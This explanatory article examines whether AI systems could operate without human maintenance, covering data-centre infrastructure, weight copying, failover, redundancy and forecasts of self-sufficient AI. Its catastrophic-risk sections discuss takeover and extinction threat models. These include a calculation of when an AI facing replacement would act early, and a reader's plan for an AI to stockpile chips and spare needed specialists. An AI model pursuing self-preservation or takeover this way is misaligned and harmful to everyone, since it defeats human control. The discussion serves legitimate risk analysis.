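# Could AI Systems Run Without Human Maintenance?

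## What an AI system runs on, and the people who keep it running

An artificial intelligence (AI) system such as a chatbot or a coding agent is a computer program that runs on physical machines. The largest systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of computers and can use as much electricity as a town. People build the data centres, run the power stations, make the chips and replace the parts that break. Forecasters and people who study catastrophic risk disagree about whether AI systems could ever do without that work. Some think that software that moves freely between computers is hard to stop because it doesn't depend on any particular machine. Others think the machines will need engineers, electricians and factory workers for decades. A third group expects robots and more capable AI to take over the work.

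### From the file to the power station

A model stores what it has learned in a file of numbers called weights. Training, the long computation that produces a model, sets their values. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a portable drive.

The file does nothing by itself. To run the model, a small program loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). The user's text goes in as numbers, and the chips combine those numbers with the weights in many successive steps to produce a probability for each word fragment that might come next. The program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process, which engineers call inference. Companies run many copies of the same model at once by loading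 the file onto more accelerators.

Accelerators sit in racks of servers, often eight to a server. Fast network links connect the accelerators, because the biggest models do not fit in the memory of one chip, and optical fibre carries requests and answers in and out of the building. Training depends most on the network. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta used 16,000 GPUs to train Llama 3 405B. In a run of that kind, the chips work in step. When they pause together to exchange results, the whole site's power draw can fall to about a quarter of its peak within seconds and rise again just as fast.

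Electricity enters the site from the high-voltage grid and passes through an uninterruptible power supply, which stores energy, usually in batteries, to carry the load briefly if the grid fails, while standby generators start. It then goes to a power supply in the rack and on to regulators next to the chip, which lower the voltage to below one volt. Mughees and colleagues give the losses at each stage, from 2–3% in the site's wiring to 8–12% in the regulators next to the chip. They put the consumption of one rack of Nvidia's recent Vera Rubin NVL72 system at 190 to 230 kilowatts, as much as well over a hundred homes use on average.

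Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which must be removed. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack. Denser racks need liquid cooling. Pumps push liquid through metal plates that sit on the chips, and a heat exchanger transfers the heat to the building's water loop, which releases it to the air outside.

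### The work people do, and how soon its absence would show

The times below are rough orders of magnitude, on the assumption that everybody stops work at once.

| Layer | What people do | How soon the lack of it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity grid | Watch the balance of supply and demand, step in after faults, reconnect what dropped off | Seconds to minutes after a fault; longer on a quiet day |
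| Cooling | Keep pumps, valves and backup systems in order; test and filter the coolant | Under a minute if the flow stops; months if the coolant slowly goes bad |
| Fuel | Extract it, move it, refill the tanks of standby generators | Days |
| Software and network | Restart failed jobs, fix faults, mend cut fibres | Hours to months |
| Servers and power equipment | Find failed parts and swap them | Months |
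| Chips | Design and make new accelerators and the machines that produce them | Years |

The grid comes first because generation has to match consumption from second to second. Automatic controls do most of that balancing, and control-room operators handle what the controls can't correct. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia triggered protective equipment at data centres across the area, and more than 3 gigawatts of demand left the grid. It was the largest event of its kind so far, according to Mughees and colleagues. Voltage rose across the region, but operators and the protection on the transmission lines prevented a cascading outage. In a similar event in 2024, facilities switched about 1.5 gigawatts of demand to their own backup supplies. A site on backup has only stored energy and fuel to run on until it can return to the grid.

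A cooling failure leaves even less time. Davis and Bizo (2023), in *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling*, use the term "ride-through time" for the worst-case interval between a loss of cooling and an interruption of the computers, and they note that it is usually much shorter with liquid cooling than with air. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the heat capacity of an eight-GPU server, including its metal and water, as 12,000 joules per degree. Eight chips at 1,000 watts each release 8,000 joules a second, so if the coolant stops moving, the server warms by about two thirds of a degree every second. GPUs in service run at roughly 50 to 72°C, according to *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026), and one older model, Nvidia's V100, begins to slow itself down near 85°C. At that rate, GPUs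 would reach 85°C in roughly 20 to 50 seconds. The chips would probably heat up faster than the server as a whole, because this estimate assumes the heat spreads evenly.

This is only a rough estimate, but better figures may follow, because ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, has asked researchers to model and measure what happens when coolant flow fails at up to 1,000 watts per chip. Designers also slow the temperature rise. ASME, the mechanical engineers' society, describes cooling loops with extra pipe volume or a small storage tank, which absorb heat while the plant responds.

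Nobody can reach a pump in 40 seconds, so the first response to the fastest failures has to be automatic. People keep that response ready through months of routine work beforehand. This work is easy to overlook because the effects of neglecting it take so long to appear. An ASHRAE bulletin covered in StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* lists liquid cooling faults that are invisible when a system first starts up and appear as damage months later. The work also takes more than one trade. With air cooling, Davis and Bizo explain, the building's staff deliver cold air to the front of the rack and the computer staff look after everything behind that point. Liquid cooling removes that clear division, and when they wrote, the industry had not agreed on how to service such a system without switching anything off.

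Chips are among the slower parts to fail. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years, so if manufacturing stopped, data centres would take years to run out of working chips. Restarting manufacturing might take even longer. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to get the factories going, though he says he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view.

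### Four kinds of independence

Much of the disagreement about whether AI "needs humans" comes from people using the phrase for at least four different needs.

An AI system need not depend on a particular computer. If one server fails, operators routinely load the same weights on another, provided a suitable one is available. Cruzes rates the ease of moving AI work between sites as low for training, medium for inference, and high for large batches of non-urgent analysis.

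An AI system can also be independent of a paying owner, if it finds its own money and rents its own machines. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* covers a post claiming that an AI earns its own resources, improves itself and replicates without human permission. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied that this was wrong. Even if the post were accurate, the AI would be a customer of a data centre where people still replaced dead power supplies, and its rent would help to pay their wages.

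An AI system is independent of repair workers if machines do the repairs or if the hardware lasts without repair. Most satellites meet this condition for as long as they work, since nobody visits them, but a satellite's software usually lasts only as long as the one computer on board. A data centre with capable robots and a warehouse of spare parts would also meet it until the parts ran out.

To keep running after that, it would need independence from human-run industry, which means mines, refineries, chip factories, power-plant builders and robot makers that all operate without people. This is by far the hardest kind of independence to get, and having the other kinds does not bring it any closer. A model with ten thousand copies in a hundred data centres can lose any one of them without harm, but it would still stop running if the power grids failed and were not restored.

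The term "sovereign AI" is also confusing. In the dispute that EtherWorld covered, it meant software that no owner controls. Cruzes uses "AI infrastructure sovereignty" to mean that a region, operator or nation can keep control of the AI systems it runs, so the term concerns which people are in charge.

### Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI

The most careful attempt to define full independence is *Self-sufficient AI*, a post of 5 January by Cotra (2026), who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as "a set of AI systems along with enabling physical infrastructure", where the systems "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if all humans suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industry that produces and powers them, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. In a note,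 she limits "indefinitely" to the point where growth runs into hard physical limits. She expects that AI will, more likely than not, reach this milestone within ten years.

The definition requires growth as well as survival. To survive, the AIs would have to operate robots that repair, and in time replace, the power system, the buildings and the chips. To make more copies, they could at first use their existing hardware more efficiently, for instance by training smaller models to do the same work. Once those savings ran out, Cotra writes, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Over the long run they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and guard against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. A data centre that robots kept running for fifty years on stored parts would not meet the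 definition. This may be stricter than some uses of the idea require, because an AI population of constant size that could replace its own chips would already have stopped needing people.

The definition also depends on what people have built and handed over to AI. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run every part of the industry if given the chance, in a world where humans still build and maintain the power plants. If those humans died, the AI might not build and deploy robots quickly enough to save the grid, though she allows that it might find a creative solution. Detecting this problem would require counting robots and inspecting factories, because testing the model alone would not reveal it. Cotra considers the definition's dependence on what has been built a merit, because she expects companies to automate their own production as soon as AI can do the work. Anyone who doubts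 that has a substantive disagreement with her.

Cotra compares her milestone with Buterin's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the translation in ChainCatcher's *Vitalik*, AGI is an AI powerful enough to continue civilisation by itself if all humans disappeared one day and someone had loaded it into a robot body. Buterin assumes the AI has a robot body, so his definition is about ability, while Cotra's AIs would have only the robots that exist at the time.

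She thinks there will probably be a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the industry and nobody can tell how replaceable they are, so she does not expect a clear moment when AI systems stop needing people. In the conversation with Lee, she suggests weaker milestones for that period: how many people a given population of AIs needs, and whether those people must be experts or could just follow an AI's instructions.

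### Why the question bears on catastrophic risk

Some researchers fear that a future AI with goals opposed to human ones might kill everybody. An AI that meant to go on existing would have a reason not to do this while it depended on human work, because data centres would shut down with nobody to run the power plants or make spare parts. AI Impacts writes of what it calls transformative AI (TAI), "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI." Cotra also concludes that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would bring about their own end too. Vermeer (2025) and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to work out how an AI could cause extinction. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, his Scientific American article, lists four things the AI would need: the objective, control of the physical systems that do the killing,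 the power to persuade people to help and to stay hidden, and the ability to carry on without human support. It would need the last because survivors would be scattered, and killing them would take further action after society had begun to collapse. The team concluded that the attempt would fail unless the AI had all four.

This argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals and needs to survive to achieve them, though AI Impacts concedes that some humans have killed others and themselves together. An AI could also destroy people and itself by accident if it overestimated its ability to manage without them. A takeover might not involve extinction at all, since Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could firmly control the world while people kept doing physical work for them. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, points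 out that once people had lost control, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction, which suggests that its dependence on people would delay the danger without removing it.

Postponement may still be useful, because the steps towards self-sufficiency are large and physical. AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its aims. Cotra, who is far less sceptical that AI could soon manage without people, also proposes watching for such steps, because a model that tried to seize power would have to work towards supplying itself.

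## The view that software is tied to no single computer

The case for this view starts from substrate independence, the property that a computation does not depend on which physical material, or substrate, carries it out. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark popularised the idea in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His short essay *Substrate-Independence* (2017) compares computation with sound. Physicists can work out how a sound wave fades, bends and echoes without knowing what air is made of, because the equation uses only one property of the gas, the speed of the wave. Similarly, Alan Turing proved that many different designs of computer can carry out exactly the same calculations, so engineers could repeatedly replace the technology inside computers while the software stayed the same.

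If an AI model is a calculation of this kind, its operators can move it from machine to machine, and losing any one machine matters little. Tegmark stresses that some hardware is still necessary. Substrate independence means that most details of the hardware don't matter, so any material will do if someone or something can arrange it into logic gates or other building blocks of a universal computer. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Hiroshi Yamakawa (2024) adopts Tegmark's point that AI software can be copied almost independently of its hardware, and then asks what technologies would keep the hardware going.

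### Running one model on different chips

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacture, but can run exactly the same model on physically different machines, which "makes the model immortal". He contrasts them with an analogue computer that uses far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own components. A model trained on such a device would be useless on any other. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes Hinton's earlier description of this kind of computation: "it dies with the hardware." The portability of digital models therefore depends on factories that can manufacture hardware precisely enough.

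*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require computation that cannot be separated from its hardware, as in a brain. If so, future systems could not be moved from one computer to another. Today's large language models, however, are digital, and operators routinely copy them.

Even digital software runs only on hardware that implements the instructions it was written for, unless it is translated. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and its *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and services* describes this mix as a deliberate strategy. Running Claude on all three is good evidence for substrate independence in practice, but it takes work. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that a misconfiguration on the TPU servers in August 2025 made Claude occasionally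 put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. An older fault came from the compiler, the program that translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so parts of the system ranked different word fragments as the most probable, and the best candidate was sometimes dropped. When engineers corrected this, they exposed a deeper compiler bug that their earlier workaround had hidden.

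The engineers needed until mid-September to fix that summer's faults, and user complaints helped them find the causes. But this was all software work, so AI systems might take it over long before they can replace a pump.

### Copying the weights

Weights can be copied exactly because they are ordinary digital data. The receiver can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and compare it with the sender's. If the checksums match, the files are almost certainly identical.

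A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 13 minutes over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is common between data centres, and about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home connection. Holding all of it in memory takes at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is a real model of this class. Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company published the full weights in July 2026 for anyone to download and run. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and its weights are in a four-bit format.

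| | Trillion-parameter example | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 1 terabyte | about 1.4 terabytes |
| Sending it at 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Sending it at 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 31 hours |
| 80-gigabyte accelerators needed to hold it | at least 13 | at least 18 |

The figures for Kimi K3 are slightly low because the four-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Both columns leave out the memory the model needs for conversations in progress. Newer chips reduce the count. The model card lists a Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as compatible, and the eight chips in such a server have more than 2 terabytes of memory in total.

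Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, another user has posted a copy of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6. Destroying every copy of a popular open model would mean finding an unknown number of disks in many countries. But running a copy takes a machine that few people own. An AI that copied itself would also need access to such a machine, and researchers have tested whether agents can get it.

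### Checkpoints, replication and failover

How operators move a model away from broken hardware depends on whether it is still in training.

During training the weights change at every step, so a crash would destroy the work unless the operators had saved a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to carry on. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a checkpoint contains the weights, the running averages that the training program uses to adjust them, the state of the random-number generators and the step count. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open models, describes a typical routine in which each server writes its share of the checkpoint about every 250 steps and a scheduled job copies the finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. The largest model took 450,000 steps of pre-training, so going back to the last checkpoint would lose at most about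 0.06% of the run. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, saves a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%.

*SCOUT* (2026) divides recovery into checkpointing, diagnosis and restart. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives typical times for this sequence for a job on 512 GPUs. Each machine regularly sends a signal, called a heartbeat, and the control software detects a missing one after about 10 seconds. It runs a health check to find the failed machine. It can then divide the work among the remaining machines in under two minutes, or bring in a replacement and load the last checkpoint in about five minutes. The guide estimates 15 to 30 such failures in a five-day run.

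Replication avoids some of this delay by keeping a second copy of the data in the memory of other machines. *PHOENIX* (2026) uses it to bring a spare machine into a running job without restarting the whole job. Replicating the computation as well requires more chips for every extra copy. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *SPARe* that failures become the norm above 100,000 GPUs, and that restarts can take up most of the training time. Their method overlaps the redundant work to keep the extra computation at two to three times the original, whereas it would keep growing with plain replication. In simulations of up to 600,000 GPUs, the method cut training time by 40 to 50% compared with plain replication, but they have not yet shown this on a real cluster of that size.

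A model in service is easier to move, because its weights no longer change and any fresh copy is as good as the old one. The difficulty is to do it without cutting off the users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviveMoE*, describe how a system at Huawei Cloud performs this failover, the automatic switch from failed hardware to working hardware:

1. A chip fails, and the process that controls it stops sending its heartbeat.
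2. The central program notices the silence and pauses work on the other chips.
3. It passes the failed chip's requests to healthy chips. The text of each conversation is still in the server's ordinary memory, so the new chip can rebuild the intermediate results that the failure destroyed.
4. The healthy chips set up their network links again without the failed one.
5. The program loads a version of the model's instructions prepared for the smaller group, restores its records of which memory belongs to which request, and continues.

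In a test with 80 chips, a full restart took 83.1 seconds and this procedure took 10.2 seconds. If the failed chip held the only copy of some weights, the system can reload them from disk, which takes longer, or run without them. Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3, a model with many specialised parts called experts, lost very little accuracy when a thirty-second of its experts were missing.

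None of this needs a person during the recovery itself, but it does need working hardware to move to. ReviveMoE handles the failure of a single chip, which it treats as possibly permanent, but not failures of several servers at once. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) explains that operators of the Aurora supercomputer start each job with a few extra "buffer" machines, and the software automatically swaps one in when another machine fails. Somebody has to replace the buffer machines as they are used up. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that 2–5% of machines in such clusters have a hardware failure each month. If every one of those failures were permanent and nobody made repairs, a 5% reserve would last between one and two and a half months.

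People also cause some failures. ByteDance's engineers consider human error inevitable because staff keep changing the data and code during a training run that lasts months, and their system can roll back a bad change automatically. A cluster that ran the same software for years with nobody touching it would at least avoid failures caused by such changes.

### Home computers and decentralised networks

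If AI could run on home computers, its operators could choose from hundreds of millions of machines. This is already realistic for small models. The smallest K2-Horizon model has 0.9 billion parameters, and its makers designed it to fit in a phone's memory, but a model that size is much weaker than the leading ones.

Large models are harder to run on a single computer. Project notes from January, Lattice's *kimi-k25-specs* (2026), conclude that a Mac Studio M3 Ultra, one of the best-equipped desktop computers on sale, can't practically run the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5. A group of home computers could share the work. Petals, a volunteer network that began in 2022, runs large models this way. Each participant's computer holds some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation.

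Kimi K3, for example, could be split across home computers. Its 93 layers average about 15 gigabytes each, so a gaming PC with a 24-gigabyte graphics card could hold one. Each layer passes on at least 7,168 numbers for each word fragment, which a home connection can send in a few milliseconds. But if a message takes 50 milliseconds to travel from one home to the next, the 93 hops for each fragment take more than 4.6 seconds, and an answer of 1,000 fragments takes about an hour and a quarter. The network could work on many answers at once, so it would suit slow batch jobs much better than conversation.

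It would also need spare copies. Suppose that each PC is switched on and connected 95% of the time. All 93 would be available less than 1% of the time. With three PCs for each layer, or 279 in total, every layer would have at least one available about 99% of the time. This assumes that the failures are unrelated.

Training over home connections is harder. In the K2-Horizon cluster, each eight-GPU server has 3.2 terabits a second of network capacity, 32,000 times that of a 100-megabit home line. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites exchange results. A full exchange of 1 terabyte would still take most of a day over a home connection.

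Decentralised markets, which rent out the computers of many separate owners, have the same limits on speed. They spread control so widely that no single company or court can switch everything off, but Buterin's objection still applies because each machine has an owner who maintains it.

### Quantum computers

Substrate independence covers quantum computers too, at least in principle, because a large enough one could carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can. The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, expect AI and quantum computing to merge. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), they argue that AI with access to quantum processors will solve problems that ordinary computers cannot, such as factoring a 2,048-bit number in hours instead of trillions of years. They count at least seventy algorithms with a quantum advantage.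 Neven has an obvious interest in the field, but even this optimistic essay describes today's processors as noisy. It mainly proposes letting AI use a quantum computer for particular tasks, so the model itself could stay on ordinary chips.

A trillion-parameter AI model could not yet move to a quantum computer. Google's Willow processor has 105 qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, and makes a few errors in every thousand operations on pairs of qubits. At eight bits per parameter, storing the model with one qubit for each bit would take 8 trillion qubits.

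Qubits can store numbers more densely, because the state of 40 qubits has just over a trillion components, one for each parameter. But for data without a simple pattern, preparing such a state takes roughly as many operations as there are numbers, so about a trillion, and a processor like Willow will probably make an error within the first few hundred. Designers have proposed a quantum memory that would load data faster, but nobody has built one at a useful scale. Reading the numbers back is just as difficult, because measuring 40 qubits gives only 40 bits and destroys the state, so the machine would have to load everything again for the next reading.

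Copying is also more limited on a quantum computer than on ordinary hardware. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and separately Dennis Dieks, proved in 1982 that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. To see why, suppose a device turns a state A into two copies, AA, and a different state B into BB. Quantum operations are linear, so if the input is the combination A + B, the output must be AA + BB. Two true copies would be (A + B)(A + B), which multiplies out to AA + AB + BA + BB. The output lacks AB and BA, so the device has not copied the combination.

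A quantum program can be copied, since its instructions and settings are ordinary numbers, but the no-cloning theorem rules out an ordinary checkpoint in the middle of a quantum calculation. Error correction can protect the state by spreading it over many qubits, and teleportation can move it to another machine, though this destroys the original. If the hardware fails partway through, the calculation generally has to start again.

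Moving an AI to quantum hardware would also make it more dependent on maintenance, because quantum machines need more care than the chips they would replace. Processors like Willow work at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, inside refrigerators that depend on pumps and helium, including the rare isotope helium-3. The qubits' properties drift, so their control settings need frequent recalibration, which software can partly automate. Designs that use trapped ions or atoms don't need to keep their qubits this cold, but they need lasers and vacuum chambers. Every design also needs ordinary computers to control it.

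### How far redundancy protects an AI

Suppose an AI runs at ten sites, any one of which is enough to keep it going, and each site has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. This calculation is the main mathematical argument that software spread over many computers is very hard to lose, and it is a strong one when the threats are fires, floods and bankrupt operators.

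The weak point is the assumption that sites fail independently. One event can disable many machines at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If there is also a 1% yearly chance of an event that stops every site, and each site otherwise has a 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all *n* sites becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ.

| Number of sites | Chance of losing all, independent failures only | With a 1% common cause |
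|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1.00% |

After the third site, extra copies hardly help, and only reducing the common cause of failure would. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards against AI that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same infrastructure, so what they depend on matters more than how many there are. Variety helps more than extra copies do. In August 2025, for example, a misconfiguration at Anthropic affected its TPU servers but not the versions of Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

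Variety of this kind cannot remove one common cause of failure, the absence of people, because every site in every country relies on human repair. Without people, a site that failed would stay lost, though the sites would not all fail on the same day. The one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if all ten sites are working at the start of the year, which repair crews normally ensure. Without repairs, the losses add up. Even if each surviving site still had only a 10% chance of failing each year, the chance that all ten had failed would be 1.4% after ten years, 27% after twenty and 65% after thirty.

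Running on more sites would help the AI last longer, but survival time would grow much more slowly than the number of sites. On the same assumptions, the last of ten sites would survive on average nearly three times as long as a single site, and the last of a hundred about five times as long. These figures are overestimates because they leave out the ageing of the chips and assume that the sites fail independently, when many of them draw power from the same grid.

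## The view that people and their institutions remain necessary

If nobody makes repairs, running an AI at more sites delays its failure but does not prevent it. Those who expect AI to need people for a long time start from this fact. They add that machines have been slow to take over physical work, and that data centres get their parts and power through markets and laws that people run.

### Why killing everybody might be suicide

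AI Impacts makes the first of these points in an essay called *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*. It answers Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who warned in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Both sides can lose a conflict, the essay replies. The reasoning has five steps:

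1. People run the power plants and do much of the work of making and fitting new parts.
2. Replacing worn-out GPUs takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, whose engineers learned much of their skill on the job.
3. An AI that killed all these people would therefore destroy the system that sustains it.
4. An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to keep pursuing them.
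5. So an AI of this kind would not kill everybody until it was sure that it could do all the work itself.

Even Cotra, who expects AI to become self-sufficient fairly soon, agrees that today's AI depends on a great many workers. The dispute is about whether AI can take the last step to self-sufficiency, and AI Impacts answers four objections to the idea that it can.

The first objection is that a very capable AI could work out how to run the supply chain alone. AI Impacts grants that it might, but thinks the AI could not be confident without trying, and that relying on untested skills would put its future at risk. Good robot hands would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have fully capable hands and still find it hard to learn a trade.

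This answer works only if waiting improves the AI's chances. Suppose an AI cares only about reaching some goal, and estimates a 60% chance of reaching it if it kills everybody now. If leaving people alive and practising first would raise that chance to 80%, it should wait. But if it expects its developers to replace it next month, waiting may give it only a 10% chance, and acting now becomes the better choice. An AI under threat might therefore act long before it was sure of success.

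The second objection is that the AI could practise all the skills beforehand. AI Impacts replies that people would notice. They might even ask the AI to prove that it can recreate itself, for instance by designing von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. The essay calls that an obviously dangerous request. A more ordinary request seems more likely, though. If a chip company pays for an AI to run its factory, the AI learns the work openly and with the owner's approval, and few people would see this as a warning sign. Cotra expects companies to use AI this way.

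The third objection is that the AI could enslave people with the right skills, or persuade them to help, until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts considers this possible but difficult, because the workers are numerous, widely scattered and perhaps politically divided. But an AI might not have to persuade most of them. Copper miners already supply data centres without thinking about it, because they are paid to mine. An AI that controlled a few governments or large companies could leave everyone else in their jobs.

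The last objection is that the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts agrees that the argument doesn't apply in that case. But much of the reason to fear the AI would also disappear. The usual worry is that very different long-term goals all lead an AI to seize resources and power, a tendency known as instrumental convergence, and an AI without long-term goals would have much less reason to do so.

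A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay objects to its whole approach. The reader agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for some time and finds it interesting to ask how long, but thinks the essay does little to answer that question. The reader argues that it never considers the problem from the perspective of an AI that wanted to solve it, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce the difficulties.

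Before acting, an AI could stockpile chips and transformers. Afterwards it could run on a small share of the world's computers, strip the rest for parts, and spare the specialists whose skills it lacked. These measures would be temporary, but they weaken the last step of the argument, because the AI would only need to be sure that it could learn to do everything before its supplies ran out, not that it could do everything on the first day. The essay's point about detection still partly applies, since a stockpile big enough to matter would be hard to hide.

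A related argument is that if very capable AI arrives before machines that can maintain themselves, a collapse of civilisation would stop the AI but leave some people alive. Small groups of people lived by hunting, fishing and farming for thousands of years before anyone had electricity, which AI can't run without. This is a good reason to doubt that such an AI could kill everyone, though the collapse could still kill most of humanity.

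### Lee's forecast and the slow spread of physical machines

AI Impacts gives no dates for any of this, but Timothy B. Lee does. In his conversation with Cotra, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2026, he gives less than a 10% chance that self-sufficient AI will exist within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it will never exist. The middle two rows of the table follow from these figures.

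| When AI becomes self-sufficient | Lee's probability |
|---|---|
| Within 20 years | under 10% |
| In 20 to 50 years | over 40% |
| Later than that | 30–40% |
| Never | 10–20% |

Lee bases this on his reporting on robots and self-driving cars. Six years earlier he visited George Mason University, where a company called Starship ran delivery robots, wheeled boxes that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he doesn't think the hardware lacked any major breakthrough. He suspects a combination of the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, the cost of the people who maintain them, and thin profit margins.

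Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had more trouble with its software. Lee says that ten years ago it handled 99% of situations correctly, and observers hoped to project its progress to 99.99%. That meant cutting errors a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long it would take. The cars now work, but Lee expects it to be years before most taxis are driverless, because Waymo has to build factories and win approval from regulators.

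He thinks replacing people altogether would require humanoid robots, and that today's robots fall far short, partly because human hands are much better. Once a prototype has all the abilities of a person, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair.

A rough calculation gives a similar range. Cotra mentions a current output of about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If output doubled every year, factories would have built 100 million in total after about 14 years and a billion after about 17. If it doubled every two years, reaching those totals would take about 24 and 31 years. Lee accepts that such growth is predictable once it has begun, but he doubts that it has, because the robots now on sale are not yet the kind needed.

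He also worries more about keeping robots running than about building them. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week and has to go back to the factory is not worth buying, he says, whereas a human body can work for decades. If each of 100 million robots broke down once a week and took a technician four hours to repair, the repairs would be full-time work for 10 million people. If each robot broke down once a year, about 190,000 technicians would be enough. Robots skilled enough to repair one another would need no technicians.

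In the meantime, Lee expects people and machines to keep working side by side. For most tasks, a simple robot fixed to the factory floor costs less than a humanoid, lasts longer and can do 90% of the job, as long as somebody puts the box of parts next to it. A company can automate 95 to 99% of the work this way, hire people for the rest and then expand. The number of workers need not fall, because if machines take over 99% of a job and output grows a hundredfold, the company needs as many people as before.

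That last 1% is also spread around the world. If a factory needs a mineral from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what the machines cannot. Other people have to climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables or squeeze through crawl spaces to connect them. Because the jobs are so far apart, a small group of workers living in one place couldn't do them all.

An AI could manage without people only if machines did every essential task. Suppose there are 500 such tasks and a 99% chance that machines can do any given one. If the chances are independent, the probability that machines can do all 500 is only 0.7%. But the chances are probably not independent. A robot that can climb a pole in one town can climb one in the next, and a robot that has learned several awkward jobs may be close to learning the others. Cotra's disagreement with Lee depends largely on whether such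 general-purpose robots arrive soon.

Lee bases his 10 to 20% probability for "never" on a comparison with birds. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. The human body may be similarly hard to match. A cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to manufacture a steel or plastic hand that does the same. Lee gives this argument only limited weight because he thinks enough clever AI would probably find another way, though perhaps only after decades.

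Two companies are weak evidence for a forecast that extends over 50 years. Lee calls his view an intuition and says it's hard to put a number on it. Starship and Waymo also relied on human engineers. AI that did the engineering might shorten that part of the delay, but it would still have to wait while somebody built a factory or ran a motor for a year to see whether it lasted. Lee says he would change his mind if humanoid robots became numerous, cheap and easy to repair faster than he expects. Even clumsy robots would count, since people could redesign other machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

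### Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies

In a 2024 study, Yamakawa listed 21 "self-sustaining technologies" that AI would need to last in the physical world without people.

| Group | Technologies |
|---|---|
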